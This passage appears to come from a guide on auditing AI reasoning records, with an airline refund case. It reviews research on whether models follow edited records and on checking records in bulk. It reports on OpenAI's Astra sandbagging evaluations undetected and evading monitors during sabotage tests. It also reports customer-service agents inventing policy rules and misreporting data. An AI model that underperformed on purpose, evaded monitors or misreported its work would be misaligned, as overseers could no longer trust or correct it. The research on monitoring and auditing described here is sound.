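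- *Fact-checking* (AVeriTeC). The record answers up to seven yes-or-no questions about a claim, and these answers determine whether the verdict is "supported" or "refuted".
- *Table checking* (TabFact). The record is a query in a small formal language, and running the query shows whether a statement about a table is true.
- *Code tracing* (CRUXEval). The record lists the value of each variable as a short Python function runs, and these values determine what the function returns.

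The model first wrote a record and an answer. Somov and colleagues then edited the record, placed it at the start of the model's reply, and had the model complete only the answer, with the input unchanged. If the model's record was correct, they introduced an error, which they call a counterfactual edit. If it was wrong, they replaced it with the correct record.

One code example is a function that adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the correct record has y = 4 and the answer is 8. The edited record has y = 7, so a model that follows it should answer 14, and an answer of 8 shows that the model ignored the edit.

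Two chemistry examples concern the energy needed to remove electrons from silicon. In one, the model marked seven points True and gave a grade of 7. After Somov and colleagues changed one of these to False, it gave 6. In the other, the model marked four points True but gave a grade of 6. The researchers describe this checklist as supporting a 6, but by their own counting rule it supports a 4. When they substituted the correct checklist, which has two points marked True, the model gave 2, following this checklist even though it had not followed its own.

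Cases like these call for two measures, one taken before the edit and one that covers both stages:

```
self-consistency     =  share of cases in which
                        the first answer matches the model's own record

strong faithfulness  =  share of cases in which
                        the first answer matches the model's own record
                        AND the second answer matches the edited record
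```

Suppose the airline tests ten refund decisions. In eight, the model's answer matches its record. In five of those eight, the new answer also matches the edited record. Self-consistency is then 0.8 and strong faithfulness is 0.5. The gap of 0.3 comes from three decisions that would have satisfied an auditor who only compared answers with records.

### What happened after the edits

Somov and colleagues put the average gap at around 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four benchmarks. That range fits their main table if one leaves out the largest model, Qwen3-235B. The averages for all 12 models are slightly different:

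| Benchmark | Self-consistency | Strong faithfulness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 46% | 18 |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 46% | 24 |
| Table checking | 29% | 22% | 7 |
| Code tracing | 46% | 23% | 24 |

(The gaps come from the unrounded averages.)

The models' answers matched their own queries in only 29% of table-checking cases, which left little room for a fall, so the small gap there is not a good sign. The smallest Llama model has a gap of zero on this benchmark because its answers never matched its queries. Reports of the gap should therefore include self-consistency.

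Qwen3-235B, the largest model, had the largest gap. On code tracing, its answers matched its own records in 74% of cases, but its strong faithfulness was only 16%. The figures for the smaller Qwen-3 32B were 66% and 24%. Size alone doesn't explain these gaps, because Llama-3.1 70B had a smaller one, with 60% and 43%. On chemistry grading, these three large models did comparatively well, with gaps of 6 to 13 points.

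Some of the low scores probably reflect formatting failures rather than unfaithfulness. On fact-checking, Qwen3-235B chose the right verdict in only 40% of cases, and in none under the researchers' most forceful instructions. Random guessing between two verdicts would be right about half the time. The most likely explanation is that many replies did not contain a verdict in the form the scoring program expected, and the program would count those replies as unfaithful.

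### When ignoring an edit is sensible

The edited record contradicts the input. In the code example, the function and its input are still in the prompt, and 3 + 1 is not 7. A good programmer who found y = 7 in the trace would assume it was a mistake and answer 8. The booking in the refund prompt also still has a departure date of 15 March. An airline would normally want a model to catch errors in its own record, but this kind of test counts the correction as a failure. The standard prompt also didn't mention that somebody might have edited the record.

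If the models were mainly protecting correct answers from bad records, they should have accepted corrections more readily than counterfactual edits, because a corrected record agrees with the input. Somov and colleagues mostly found the opposite, especially on chemistry grading and table checking. This counts against that explanation, although the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers could only correct records that the model had got wrong, and those cases were probably harder.

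The experiments also tested stronger instructions. One prompt told the model that the record might have been altered and should take priority over the input. A more forceful prompt told it to treat the record as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and said that only compliance with the record mattered. With the more forceful prompt, answering from the input is no longer a reasonable reading of the task.

Averaged over the 12 models, the most forceful prompt raised strong faithfulness from 46% to 48% on chemistry grading and from 46% to 51% on fact-checking. Results for individual models varied widely. Qwen-3 32B rose from 50% to 76% on fact-checking, and Qwen3-235B from 70% to 86% on chemistry grading, while Llama-3.1 8B fell from 27% to 17% on chemistry grading. On code tracing, Qwen3-235B stayed at about 14%. Sensible error correction may explain some of the gap on fact-checking, where several larger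 models followed the record once told to, but it can't explain much of the gap on code tracing.

A clerk who is trying to correct a decision also has less reason to care whether the model's behaviour is sensible. Suppose the clerk learns that the airline has moved the flight to 25 March, and changes F3 in the record before the booking system is updated. The clerk expects a full refund, but the model may rely on the old booking and refuse it. If the airline has told its staff that they can steer decisions by editing records, the edit has to work even when it conflicts with the input.

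### Hard calculations and shortcuts

A model may also miss the edit's consequence because it can't do the calculation. A small language model, for example, can struggle to count the True entries in a list of eight. If it reads the edited checklist but miscounts, its results will look the same as those of a model that never read the checklist.

Chemistry grading fits this explanation. Larger models generally had smaller gaps, as one would expect if they were better at counting.

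Larger Qwen models tended to have larger gaps on code tracing. A capable model can work out what a short function returns from the code alone, so it needs the trace less. Somov and colleagues call this a bypass. In fact-checking, models can similarly answer without using the record. The researchers also tested 11 of the models without a record. These models chose the right verdict in 82% of cases without one and about 61% with one, so they evidently didn't need the record to reach a verdict.

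A refund decision is probably closer to code tracing. The booking, the cancellation time and two short clauses are all in the prompt, and a good model can decide the case directly from them. So the airline should not assume that a stronger model will depend more on its record.

These results may not fully apply to current systems. The Qwen-3 models can reason at length before answering, but the researchers switched this mode off to compare the models fairly. The experiments used 12 openly available models from 2024 or 2025 and no closed frontier models. A newer model that reasons first might detect the conflict between the booking and the record and respond with a question about which is right. It might also be better at deciding the case without the record.

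### Having a program compute the answer

Somov and colleagues next moved the final calculation from the model to a tool, a separate program that applies the fixed function. The model still writes the record but then passes it to the tool, whose result counts as the answer. For chemistry grading, the model sends a list of True and False values and the tool returns the grade. After an edit, the model only has to pass on the edited record instead of its original one.

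They tested eight models this way, and in most combinations of model and benchmark the gap fell below 0.03. The main exceptions were small models that had trouble writing the tool call. On chemistry grading, the gap was still 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B. The size of the improvement is less certain than the final gaps, because the starting figures are inconsistent. For example, Qwen-3 8B's original gap on fact-checking is 0.63 in the discussion of the tool but 0.41 in the main table.

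The tool removes both the difficult calculation and the opportunity for a bypass, so its success doesn't show which of them caused the original gap. Somov and colleagues take the improvement on code tracing as confirmation of a bypass, because the larger Qwen models had the most room to improve. The original gap grew with model size, which is better evidence for that conclusion.

The tool also made the answers less accurate on three of the four benchmarks:

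| Benchmark | Correct answers, model computes the answer | Correct answers, tool computes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 28% | 29% |
| Fact-checking | 59% | 50% |
| Table checking | 49% | 28% |
| Code tracing | 40% | 30% |

Badly written tool calls probably cause some of this loss, but a loss would also occur if the models had been bypassing their records. A model with a faulty record can still reach the right answer from the input, whereas the tool turns a faulty record into a wrong answer. An airline that switches to a tool may make worse decisions at first because its records were worse than anyone had noticed.

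The airline's software can read the record directly instead of relying on the model to copy it, then check it and calculate the refund. This also prevents copying errors.

The answer then depends on the record, but other influences can still affect which premises the model puts in it. If the model tends to favour furious passengers and leaves F3 and R2 out of their records, the program will correctly calculate a full refund from the remaining premises.

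Somov and colleagues kept the input fixed, so their tests could not detect this kind of influence. The airline could look for it by changing the input, as Turpin did. It would run the same booking many times, half with a calm message and half with a furious one, and compare the premises in the records. If the departure date is missing more often after furious messages, the message affects which premises the model chooses, though it appears in none of the records.

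### Training a model to follow edits

A developer might prefer to train the model to follow its records. Somov and colleagues tried this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable. In each pair, the preferred response followed an edited record and the other kept the original answer. They trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, with these results for strong faithfulness:

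| Benchmark | Qwen-3 8B, before and after | Llama-3.1 8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 52% → 73% | 27% → 29% |
| Fact-checking | 31% → 29% | 26% → 29% |
| Table checking | 19% → 26% | 17% → 18% |
| Code tracing | 30% → 37% | 22% → 34% |

Somov and colleagues call the gains substantial, which is fair for Qwen on chemistry grading, but most of the other changes are small. Llama's gain on code tracing is 12 points, but its score varied by about 14 points (one standard deviation) across three training runs, so the gain may be partly due to chance.

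On fact-checking, training raised Qwen's accuracy from 63% to 92% and the share of its answers that matched its own records from 72% to 93%. Strong faithfulness hardly changed, so the gap widened from 41 points to 64. This is worrying because anyone who looked only at the usual measures, accuracy and matching records, would conclude that the training had worked very well.

### Whether a step uses only its listed inputs

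Each step in a record also lists the entries it depends on. For C2, these are C1 and R2. If the tone of the passenger's message also affected C2, the list is incomplete, even if C2 follows from C1 and R2.

Cohen and Cohen devised a test for this, using the function-call traces of Program Trace Prompting. They call a step *modular* if its output depends only on its declared inputs. To test a step, they give the model the function's name and inputs without the rest of the trace. They then put the result back into the trace and have the model continue. If the step is modular, the new traces should, on average, look much the same as the originals.

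Cohen and Cohen first built a step that could not be modular. In the sports task described earlier, consistent_sports compares the player's sport with the sport of the action. They removed the player's sport from its inputs, which should have made the comparison impossible. Accuracy stayed high, at 98.4% compared with 97.4% for the normal version, because the model could still read the player's sport higher up in the trace.

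Next they ran the altered step in isolation. Its output matched the original only 56.8% of the time, as expected when half the input to a comparison is missing. Yet the final answers were still 97.4% correct. When the model continued the trace, it often added a second consistent_sports call, which had access to the earlier text and gave the right result. The only visible sign was a rise in the average number of steps from 4.30 to 4.65.

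The model had recovered from a bad step by adding another step, so a test of the record that checks only final answers can miss the error. Cohen and Cohen therefore also compare the number of steps and the sequence of function names. In their main tests, correctness was the least useful of the three measures.

A second experiment is a control. Cutting off a trace and having the model continue can change the result even if no step is replaced, so Cohen and Cohen measured this effect separately for the steps that had failed the first test.

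They then tested about 25 steps from 12 language tasks, such as recommending films and spotting sarcasm. Only three changed the traces significantly, and the control could explain one of those. The two clear failures came from a task about finding errors in translations. Steps in more mechanical tasks did worse. Of the seven they examined closely, one for negating logical expressions was not modular, one for rewriting arithmetic probably wasn't, and another three were unclear because of the control.

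Most steps therefore passed, but a pass is only weak evidence. For the mechanical tasks, Cohen and Cohen used 30 questions each, so they could easily have missed a small dependence. In many cases, the isolated step also gave the same output as before, so the continued trace does not show whether the model would have followed a different output. The edits in *Breaking the Chain* test this. An airline that wants to know whether the tone of a message affects C2 would need both methods. Running steps individually takes many more model calls than producing the trace once.

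### Evidence from inside the model

All these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to its internal calculations can sometimes compare them with what it writes.

Anthropic asked in 2025 whether the steps Claude writes are the ones it took or a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached. Its researchers traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This is a valid explanation of why 36 + 59 = 95, but a false account of how the model reached the answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* also describes a mathematical example in which Claude first settled on an answer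 and then found steps that led to it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) examines the intermediate steps themselves in several Claude models. A model represents what it has computed so far as long lists of numbers. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern in these numbers that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. They could then detect words that the model was in some sense ready to use but hadn't written, and swap one for another.

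In one test, the model has to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found its pattern inside the model. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 similar questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

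The same method revealed longer calculations. When Opus 4.5 had to give the value of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 immediately, the intermediate results 21 and 42 became prominent inside the model in that order, followed by the answer, 49. The model had carried out the three steps that a record would set out, without writing them down. A model that can do this doesn't need to write a record to decide an easy refund case, and may have reached its decision before it starts writing.

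Another experiment suggests how a model's report can fail to match its decision. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. Information about the language was evidently affecting the model's writing by a route that the swap had not changed.

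A record is also a kind of report, so the same separation could occur. The pattern that leads the model to write "source: policy, clause 1" may differ from the one that leads it to grant the refund. Nobody has shown this for justification records, and the language experiment compares answering a question with continuing a text, which are quite different tasks.

Some of the evidence is more favourable to written reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest of these word patterns throughout part of the model and gave it school mathematics problems. Its performance fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. They interpret this as the model writing down results that it would otherwise have to keep internally. If so, its answers depended on the written steps, at least on problems hard enough to need them.

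These methods are not yet practical for auditing refunds. They require access to the model's internals, which an airline using a closed model doesn't have. The method can normally find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues consider the results approximate and incomplete. Almost a third of the swaps on the best models failed to produce the expected answer.

### Less informative reasoning in newer models

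Free-text reasoning has been useful to developers partly because it has tended to reveal models' plans. A program or a person can monitor the text for signs of misconduct, even if it isn't a full account of the model's calculations. *Monitorability* is how well this monitoring works.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model was less monitorable than its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better able to control what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. The model's technical documentation calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" (quoted in The Stack's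 *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*).

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so they measure its abilities more than its usual behavior. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text, and reported that the model broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Even so, OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models that don't depend on reading their reasoning.

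OpenAI tested free-text reasoning, and the results may differ for a record. But a model that can keep incriminating details out of its prose can presumably keep them out of a list of premises too. The airline can still check the dates and clauses Astra gives as it would check another model's, though it has less reason to treat a record with nothing suspicious in it as evidence that nothing else affected the decision.

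Changes in how developers build models may make this harder. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that runs some of its layers repeatedly so the model can do more work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

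## Auditing many records for reasoning errors

Intervention tests take extra model calls for every decision, and an airline's staff can't read ten thousand refund records. A structured audit takes much less computation and reading. Somebody writes a query for one fault, such as a skipped rule, and a program runs it over every stored record. A typicality audit flags records whose sequence of steps is unusual, so it doesn't need a list of faults.

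### From a written method to a query

The procedure for a structured audit has five steps:

1. Write down the method that the model should follow. For refunds, the airline might require the model to check the cancellation time against clause 1 and the departure date against clause 2.
2. Turn each requirement into a query that a record either passes or fails.
3. Run the queries over all the records.
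4. Compare how often the answer is correct when a record passes and when it fails.
5. Read a sample from both groups.

Step 4 needs correct answers to compare with, so clerks have to decide a random sample of the cases themselves. In step 5, the records that fail a query show whether it flags harmless differences, and the records that pass may contain faults that nobody thought to write a query for.

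The readers should not know which group a record came from. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) describes a careful version of this, in which the auditor sees one piece of reasoning at a time, without the correct answer, and rates it as supported, refuted or uncertain. If it is refuted, the auditor also names the first invalid step. A second model or a person then rechecks some of the verdicts.

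The flawed refund record grants a full refund without mentioning clause 2. If the airline stores its records as a table with one row per entry, this query in Python finds every record with the same fault:

```python
refunds = entries[(entries.kind == "conclusion") &
                  (entries.text == "full refund")]
clause2 = entries[entries.source == "policy, clause 2"]

flagged = set(refunds.record_id) - set(clause2.record_id)
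```

The first statement selects the entries whose conclusion is "full refund", and the second selects the entries that cite clause 2. The last line lists the records that have a "full refund" entry but no entry that cites clause 2.

Whoever writes this query has to know that clause 2 exists. Leng and colleagues avoid this requirement by comparing the number of evaluation steps with the number of rules that analyze_input returned, but the check works only if analyze_input returned the full list. If the model had listed and evaluated only R1 for the refund, the counts would match and the record would pass. The list of required rules should therefore come from the policy.

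The query also flags correct refunds. A passenger whose flight leaves in two months is entitled to a refund, and a model might reasonably not mention clause 2. The method the airline wrote down in step 1 determines whether that omission is a fault. A record that lists clause 2 but never uses it can also pass, so a stricter query would require a conclusion that points to both clause 2 and the departure date.

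### Skipped rules in medical scores

Leng and colleagues based their medical queries on a study of the training examples. For the kind of calculation that adds up points from a list of rules, they ran seven queries on the records of their trained model, which got 43.2% of these scores right:

| What the query checks | Records that failed | Correct answers among failures | Correct answers among passes |
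|---|---|---|---|
| The rule outputs add up to the stated total | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| One evaluate_rule step for each rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| get_data used for every rule | 13.4% | 22% | 47% |
| One get_data step for each extracted rule | 13.2% | 22% | 46% |
| The extracted rules form a list | 1.6% | 0% | 44% |
| Exactly one sum_rules step | 1.1% | 0% | 44% |
| analyze_input has three outputs | 0.8% | 0% | 44% |

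The differences for the four common faults are statistically significant at the 5% level. The three rare faults have the largest differences but very little data. The percentages fit a test set of 380 cases, so these faults probably occurred in only three to six records each.

To see how useful the skipped-rule query would be in practice, take 100 typical cases:

| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Total |
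|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for skipping a rule | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Not flagged | 46 | 40 | 86 |
| Total | 57 | 43 | 100 |

About 11 of the 14 flagged answers are wrong, so a flag is a good reason to check a case. But the query finds only 11 of the 57 wrong answers, roughly a fifth. More than half of the unflagged answers are also wrong, so passing is only weak evidence that an answer is right. A reviewer who checked 14 cases at random would expect to find eight wrong answers, three fewer than by checking the 14 flagged ones.

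Running all the queries would find more errors, though probably not many times more, because a model that skips a rule is also likely to skip the data for it.

The table also doesn't prove that skipping a rule caused the wrong answers. Long, confusing notes could make a model both skip rules and misread measurements. In the three flagged cases with the right answer, the skipped rule may have been worth no points for that patient. The reasoning was still faulty, and the same omission could change another patient's score.

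Some queries do not apply to every record. If analyze_input fails to produce a usable list of rules, for example, a program has nothing to compare the evaluation steps with. It should then report "not applicable" rather than pass or fail, because counting these records as passes would make some of the most flawed ones appear free of errors.

### An arithmetic check that half the records failed

In the other kind of medical calculation, the model puts the patient's values into a formula. One query used Python to evaluate each expression before and after the model simplified it, and 49.0% of the records failed this check. Yet the answers were correct in 84% of the records that failed and 83% of those that passed.

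This is because the query required exact equality, whereas the answer key accepted any number within a set tolerance. For example, a model calculating body mass index for someone who weighs 70 kg and is 1.75 m tall might simplify 70 / 1.75² to 22.86. Python gets 22.857142…, so harmless rounding makes the record fail the query.

An auditor who reported only the failure rate would have raised a false alarm about half the records. Comparing accuracy, as in step 4, exposes the problem, and adding a tolerance to the query would fix it. The other queries on the formula records also showed no significant difference in accuracy. The most common fault they found was a badly formatted result, in 22.0% of the records.

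Leng and colleagues ran similar queries on two models that they had prompted, but not trained, to write records. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resembled the trained model on the rule-based scores. It failed to evaluate every rule in 15.8% of its records. Its answers were correct in 18% of those records, compared with 43% of the rest.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly ever skipped a rule, but it often applied the rules incorrectly. Only 1.6% of its records failed the same query, yet it got 31.1% of the scores right, compared with 38.7% for Claude. An airline that chose between the two models by how often their records passed this query would pick the less accurate one.

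### Records with unusual steps

Hand-written queries find only the faults that somebody has thought of. Leng and colleagues therefore also tried a statistical method. A program reduces each record to its sequence of step names and throws away everything else. A correct refund record might become:

```
list_rules get_data evaluate_rule get_data evaluate_rule decide
```

The record with the missing clause would be shorter:

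```
list_rules get_data evaluate_rule decide
```

The program then estimates how probable each sequence is, given all the others. The simplest way is to count how often each step name occurs across all the records and multiply the frequencies of the names in a sequence. An n-gram model does this with the frequencies of runs of *n* consecutive names. If the pair "evaluate_rule, get_data" is common and "evaluate_rule, evaluate_rule" is rare, a record containing the rare pair gets a lower probability.

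A more elaborate method, the hidden Markov model, assumes that the writer moves through a few unobserved stages, perhaps collecting data and then applying rules, and that each stage has its own probabilities for the next step. The program estimates the stages from the sequences. All of these methods can be used without knowing which answers are correct.

After ranking the trained model's records by probability, Leng and colleagues compared the least typical third with the most typical third:

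| Calculation | Statistical model | Correlation with correct answers | Correct in least typical third | Correct in most typical third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | Single step names | 0.25 | 72% | 95% |
| Formulas | Runs of three names | 0.26 | 72% | 95% |
| Formulas | Hidden Markov, three stages | 0.26 | 72% | 97% |
| Rules | Single step names | 0.17 | 32% | 57% |
| Rules | Runs of two names | 0.17 | 32% | 57% |

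The correlation is Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when typicality and correctness are unrelated. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.26 across the statistical models. These correlations are modest, but a gap of about 25 points between the top and bottom thirds is large enough to help an auditor decide what to read first.

Counting single names worked almost as well as any other method, even though it ignores the order of the steps, so most of the useful information was in which steps a record contained and how many. This suggests that record length may explain part of the gap. Under the simple models, a longer record tends to get a lower probability because each extra step multiplies the probability by another fraction. Scores with many rules have longer records and may also be harder. An auditor should compare records for the same type of calculation before concluding that unusual reasoning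 causes errors.

The middle third gets no verdict. An auditor can divide the records into more groups and judge only the top and bottom ones, which widens the gap in accuracy but leaves more records without a verdict. With eight groups, three-quarters of the records get no verdict.

The method did not work on Claude Sonnet 3.5's rule-based scores. The least typical third of its records had more correct answers than the most typical third (46% against 32% with the three-stage hidden Markov model), although the difference was not statistically significant. On formulas, the more typical records had more correct answers, but the difference was significant with only one of the three statistical models tested.

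Leng and colleagues suggest that when a model makes many errors, its typical reasoning can be wrong too. This is possible, but it doesn't fully explain the result, because their own model was only slightly more accurate on these scores (43.2% against 38.7%) and still showed the expected pattern. An airline therefore has to test a typicality audit on cases with known answers before relying on it for a new model.

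They also used the audit to decide which questions to use more computing time on. A common way to improve accuracy is to have a model answer a question several times and take the most frequent answer. They drew extra answers for all but the most typical records. With a limit of five answers per question, this method needed only 55% as many answers as sampling every question five times, and it scored 46.8% against 45.3%, a gain of about three questions on a test of about 190. With a limit of 15, it did slightly worse than ordinary sampling. A single answer from the model scored 44.2%, so the audit saved computing time without clearly improving the results.

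### Looking at how the steps connect

A list of step names doesn't show which claims the answer depends on. Berdoz and colleagues extracted graphs of claims from models' prose about grid puzzles and developed a measure that uses the links between claims. Their software gives equal weight to every claim that has no premises and passes that weight along the links, splitting it evenly wherever a claim leads to several others. It then measures how widely the weight spreads over the graph.

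The reasoning has an efficiency of 0 if the weight is spread evenly over every claim in the graph, and 1 if the weight is as concentrated as it would be when spread evenly over only the claims needed to state the solution. Restating claims and following unused lines of thought both tend to lower the score.

In one comparison, a model solved the same puzzle correctly twice, but one graph was compact and the other sprawling. Across the puzzles, more efficient reasoning tended to have a larger share of correct claims and a first error later in the chain. Efficiency was not significantly related to the length of the text.

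For refunds, the links would be more useful for a simpler query, in which a program finds every record that includes the departure date but has no path from it to the decision.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

Comparing a model's answers with an answer key can't show whether the model reasoned correctly or took a shortcut. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that researchers should also check that each step is correct and that the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They need a task where a program can make these checks reliably.

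Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built such a task, PrOntoQA. A program creates a small tree of categories, some of them fictional, and turns it into simple sentences. In one example, every cat is a carnivore, no carnivore is herbivorous, and Fae is a cat. The model has to say whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous and to write out its reasoning. Because the sentences follow a simple grammar, a program can translate the reasoning back into logic and classify each step in three ways:

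- *Validity*: whether the step follows from earlier ones.
- *Atomicity*: whether it applies one rule or skips over intermediate conclusions. Going straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" skips "Fae is a carnivore".
- *Utility*: whether it helps to reach the goal. "Fae is a mammal" is true but doesn't help to show that Fae is not herbivorous.

The models tested, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, were good at individual reasoning steps but weak at planning. When several valid steps were available, they sometimes took one that led away from the goal, and often failed to find the way back.

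The results also depended on how strictly the program marked the proofs. Under the strictest standard, every step on the path to the answer had to be valid, useful and a single application of a rule. The share of proofs that met this standard was a poor predictor of the share of correct answers. It was a better predictor when the standard allowed the model to skip steps. A strict audit would apparently have rejected many proofs whose only fault was omitting obvious steps.

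These models are several generations old, but a more recent audit uses much the same approach. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the small Qwen3-4B model on artificial logic problems, each with four candidate statements, only one of which follows from the given facts. The training rewarded correct final answers in the required format, regardless of the reasoning, so the model could in principle have learned to reach right answers by bad arguments.

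To find out, Wang and colleagues gave the trained model 500 new problems, with four attempts at each. It chose the right statement in 1,768 of the 2,000 attempts. For these, a program extracted every plain assertion that someone or something has or lacks a property. It left out suppositions, which it recognised by words such as "suppose" and "might". A theorem prover then applied three tests:

| Test | Result |
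|---|---|
| The assertion follows from the facts of the problem | 94.6% of assertions |
| The output explicitly derives the chosen statement | 96.5% of outputs |
| Earlier assertions in the output imply the chosen statement | 89.4% of outputs |

The average output contained about 50 assertions, so nearly three per output did not follow from the facts. In 10.6% of the outputs (about 187), the model chose the right statement, but its earlier assertions did not imply it.

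Wang and colleagues regard 10.6% as an upper limit on unsupported answers. The true rate of bad reasoning behind right answers is probably lower, because their program couldn't credit a valid argument by elimination, in which the model rules out the other three statements, and could also reject arguments that skipped a step.

A version of the model trained directly on correct proofs did better, with 97.7% of its right answers supported by earlier assertions. Its outputs contained fewer than seven assertions on average, so it also had far fewer chances to make a mistake.

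The paper calls this a "proof-faithfulness" audit, but it tests whether the written reasoning supports the answer, not whether the reasoning caused it. The result is still encouraging about validity, because rewarding only the answer did not lead this model to produce mostly nonsense arguments. It is less clear how far the result applies to refund policies, because in these problems the prompt contains every relevant fact and the rules have no exceptions to overlook.

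### Customer-service agents that succeed by breaking rules

An AI agent that handles airline refunds also looks up bookings, changes them and writes to passengers. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) audited three leading models of 2025 on τ-bench, where a model plays a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop and another language model plays the customer. The benchmark normally judges the outcome, such as whether the booking ends up in the right state.

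Cao and colleagues added four checks on how the agent got there:

- *Policy compliance*: the agent's actions obey the written policy.
- *Policy faithfulness*: what the agent tells the customer about the policy is accurate.
- *Execution consistency*: the agent did what it claims to have done.
- *Data faithfulness*: the prices, dates and other details in its messages match the data it retrieved.

Two further checks tested whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered direct questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and the setting. For example, an agent could process a refund correctly but invent a rule to explain it.

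Reliability, measured as the share of tasks an agent completed in all four attempts, ranged from 18% to 58% before the checks. When every attempt also had to pass the checks, the range fell to between 2% and 24%, and the ranking of the models changed.

Cao and colleagues also read 131 cases themselves and found different faults in each model. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, 78% of the violations were in the two policy checks. Mistral-Large-3 mainly misreported data or rules, while GPT-5's errors were spread more widely. An airline could use these findings to decide which queries to write first for a particular model.

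The percentages are less certain than those from a theorem prover. GPT-5 did the checking, including on its own conversations, and one mistaken objection was enough to disqualify a success. *Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends treating this sort of judgment as weaker evidence than a mechanical check. The manual reading also uncovered faults in the benchmark, including tasks that did not allow for legitimate ways of helping the customer and successes that came from quirks of the simulated customer. Because the conversations were simulated, the percentages don't give an error rate for agents that deal with real passengers.

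An airline could avoid some of this uncertainty by having a program do the execution check. If an agent tells a passenger that it has issued a refund, the program can check whether the payment log contains the refund.

### Faults that bulk audits miss

Leng and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass every query in an audit and still reason incorrectly if no query covers the fault, just as a program can pass all its tests and still have a bug. Their queries also mostly examine the layout of a record, so a record with all the right steps in the right order can pass even if the model read the wrong blood pressure.

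A fault that affects every record is especially hard to find statistically. Suppose an update to the prompt accidentally deletes clause 2. From then on, nearly all the records omit the clause, so a typicality audit treats the omission as normal and may flag the few older records that apply the clause correctly. The airline is more likely to notice the fault if it compares records from before and after each prompt change, or if somebody has already written the query for clause 2.

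The airline has to join the records to its other data to catch facts that the model never mentions. For every full refund, a program can look up the departure date in the stored version of the booking and apply clause 2 itself. This catches the flawed refund whatever the record contains, but it works only for facts stored in some system.

Reasons that the model did not state are even harder to detect. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared several automatic measures of faithfulness with human labels, using free-text reasoning from openly available models. One such measure is how much the answer changes when a reasoning step is removed. Three of the measures were moderately informative when the answer was correct, but none did detectably better than chance when it was wrong. The study could have missed a small effect, but even then the measures would be of little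 help with wrong answers, which most need investigation.

The airline could check its stored records for a bias towards furious passengers by comparing refund rates for calm and furious messages about similar tickets. But furious passengers may also have stronger claims, so the airline would still need to test the model on the same booking with both kinds of message.

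## Making training labels from checked records

A check that finds a faulty step in a refund record can stop one bad refund. Developers can also use the result to train a model, as a step label that marks a single step as correct or incorrect. Programs can produce thousands of these labels, but any mistake in the check also goes into the training data.

### Why developers want step labels

Reinforcement learning for reasoning often uses an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that such rewards are reliable when the answer check is trustworthy, but do not show which steps helped. If the right decision on a ticket is to refuse a refund, a model that refuses every claim gets the same reward as one that compared the dates. A process reward depends on the steps, so it can differ between the two.

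The first labels for individual solution steps came from people. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge the steps in models' solutions to mathematics problems, then used the labels to train process reward models (PRMs), which score each step of a solution. Human labelling is expensive because an annotator has to follow the whole argument. Annotators also often disagree. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites one project that discarded 30% of its annotated solutions because agreement was too low.

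A later method, Math-Shepherd, replaced the annotators with repeated sampling. A model continues the solution several times from each step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. With eight continuations per step, labelling a ten-step solution takes 80 model runs.

This score measures correctness only approximately. Suppose a refund record starts with the mistaken step "full refund, from F2 and R1". If six of eight continuations apply clause 2 and reverse the decision, the mistaken step scores 0.75. A correct step can get a low score if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model. A solver's result for a step doesn't depend on what the model writes next.

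### Problems that come with their proofs

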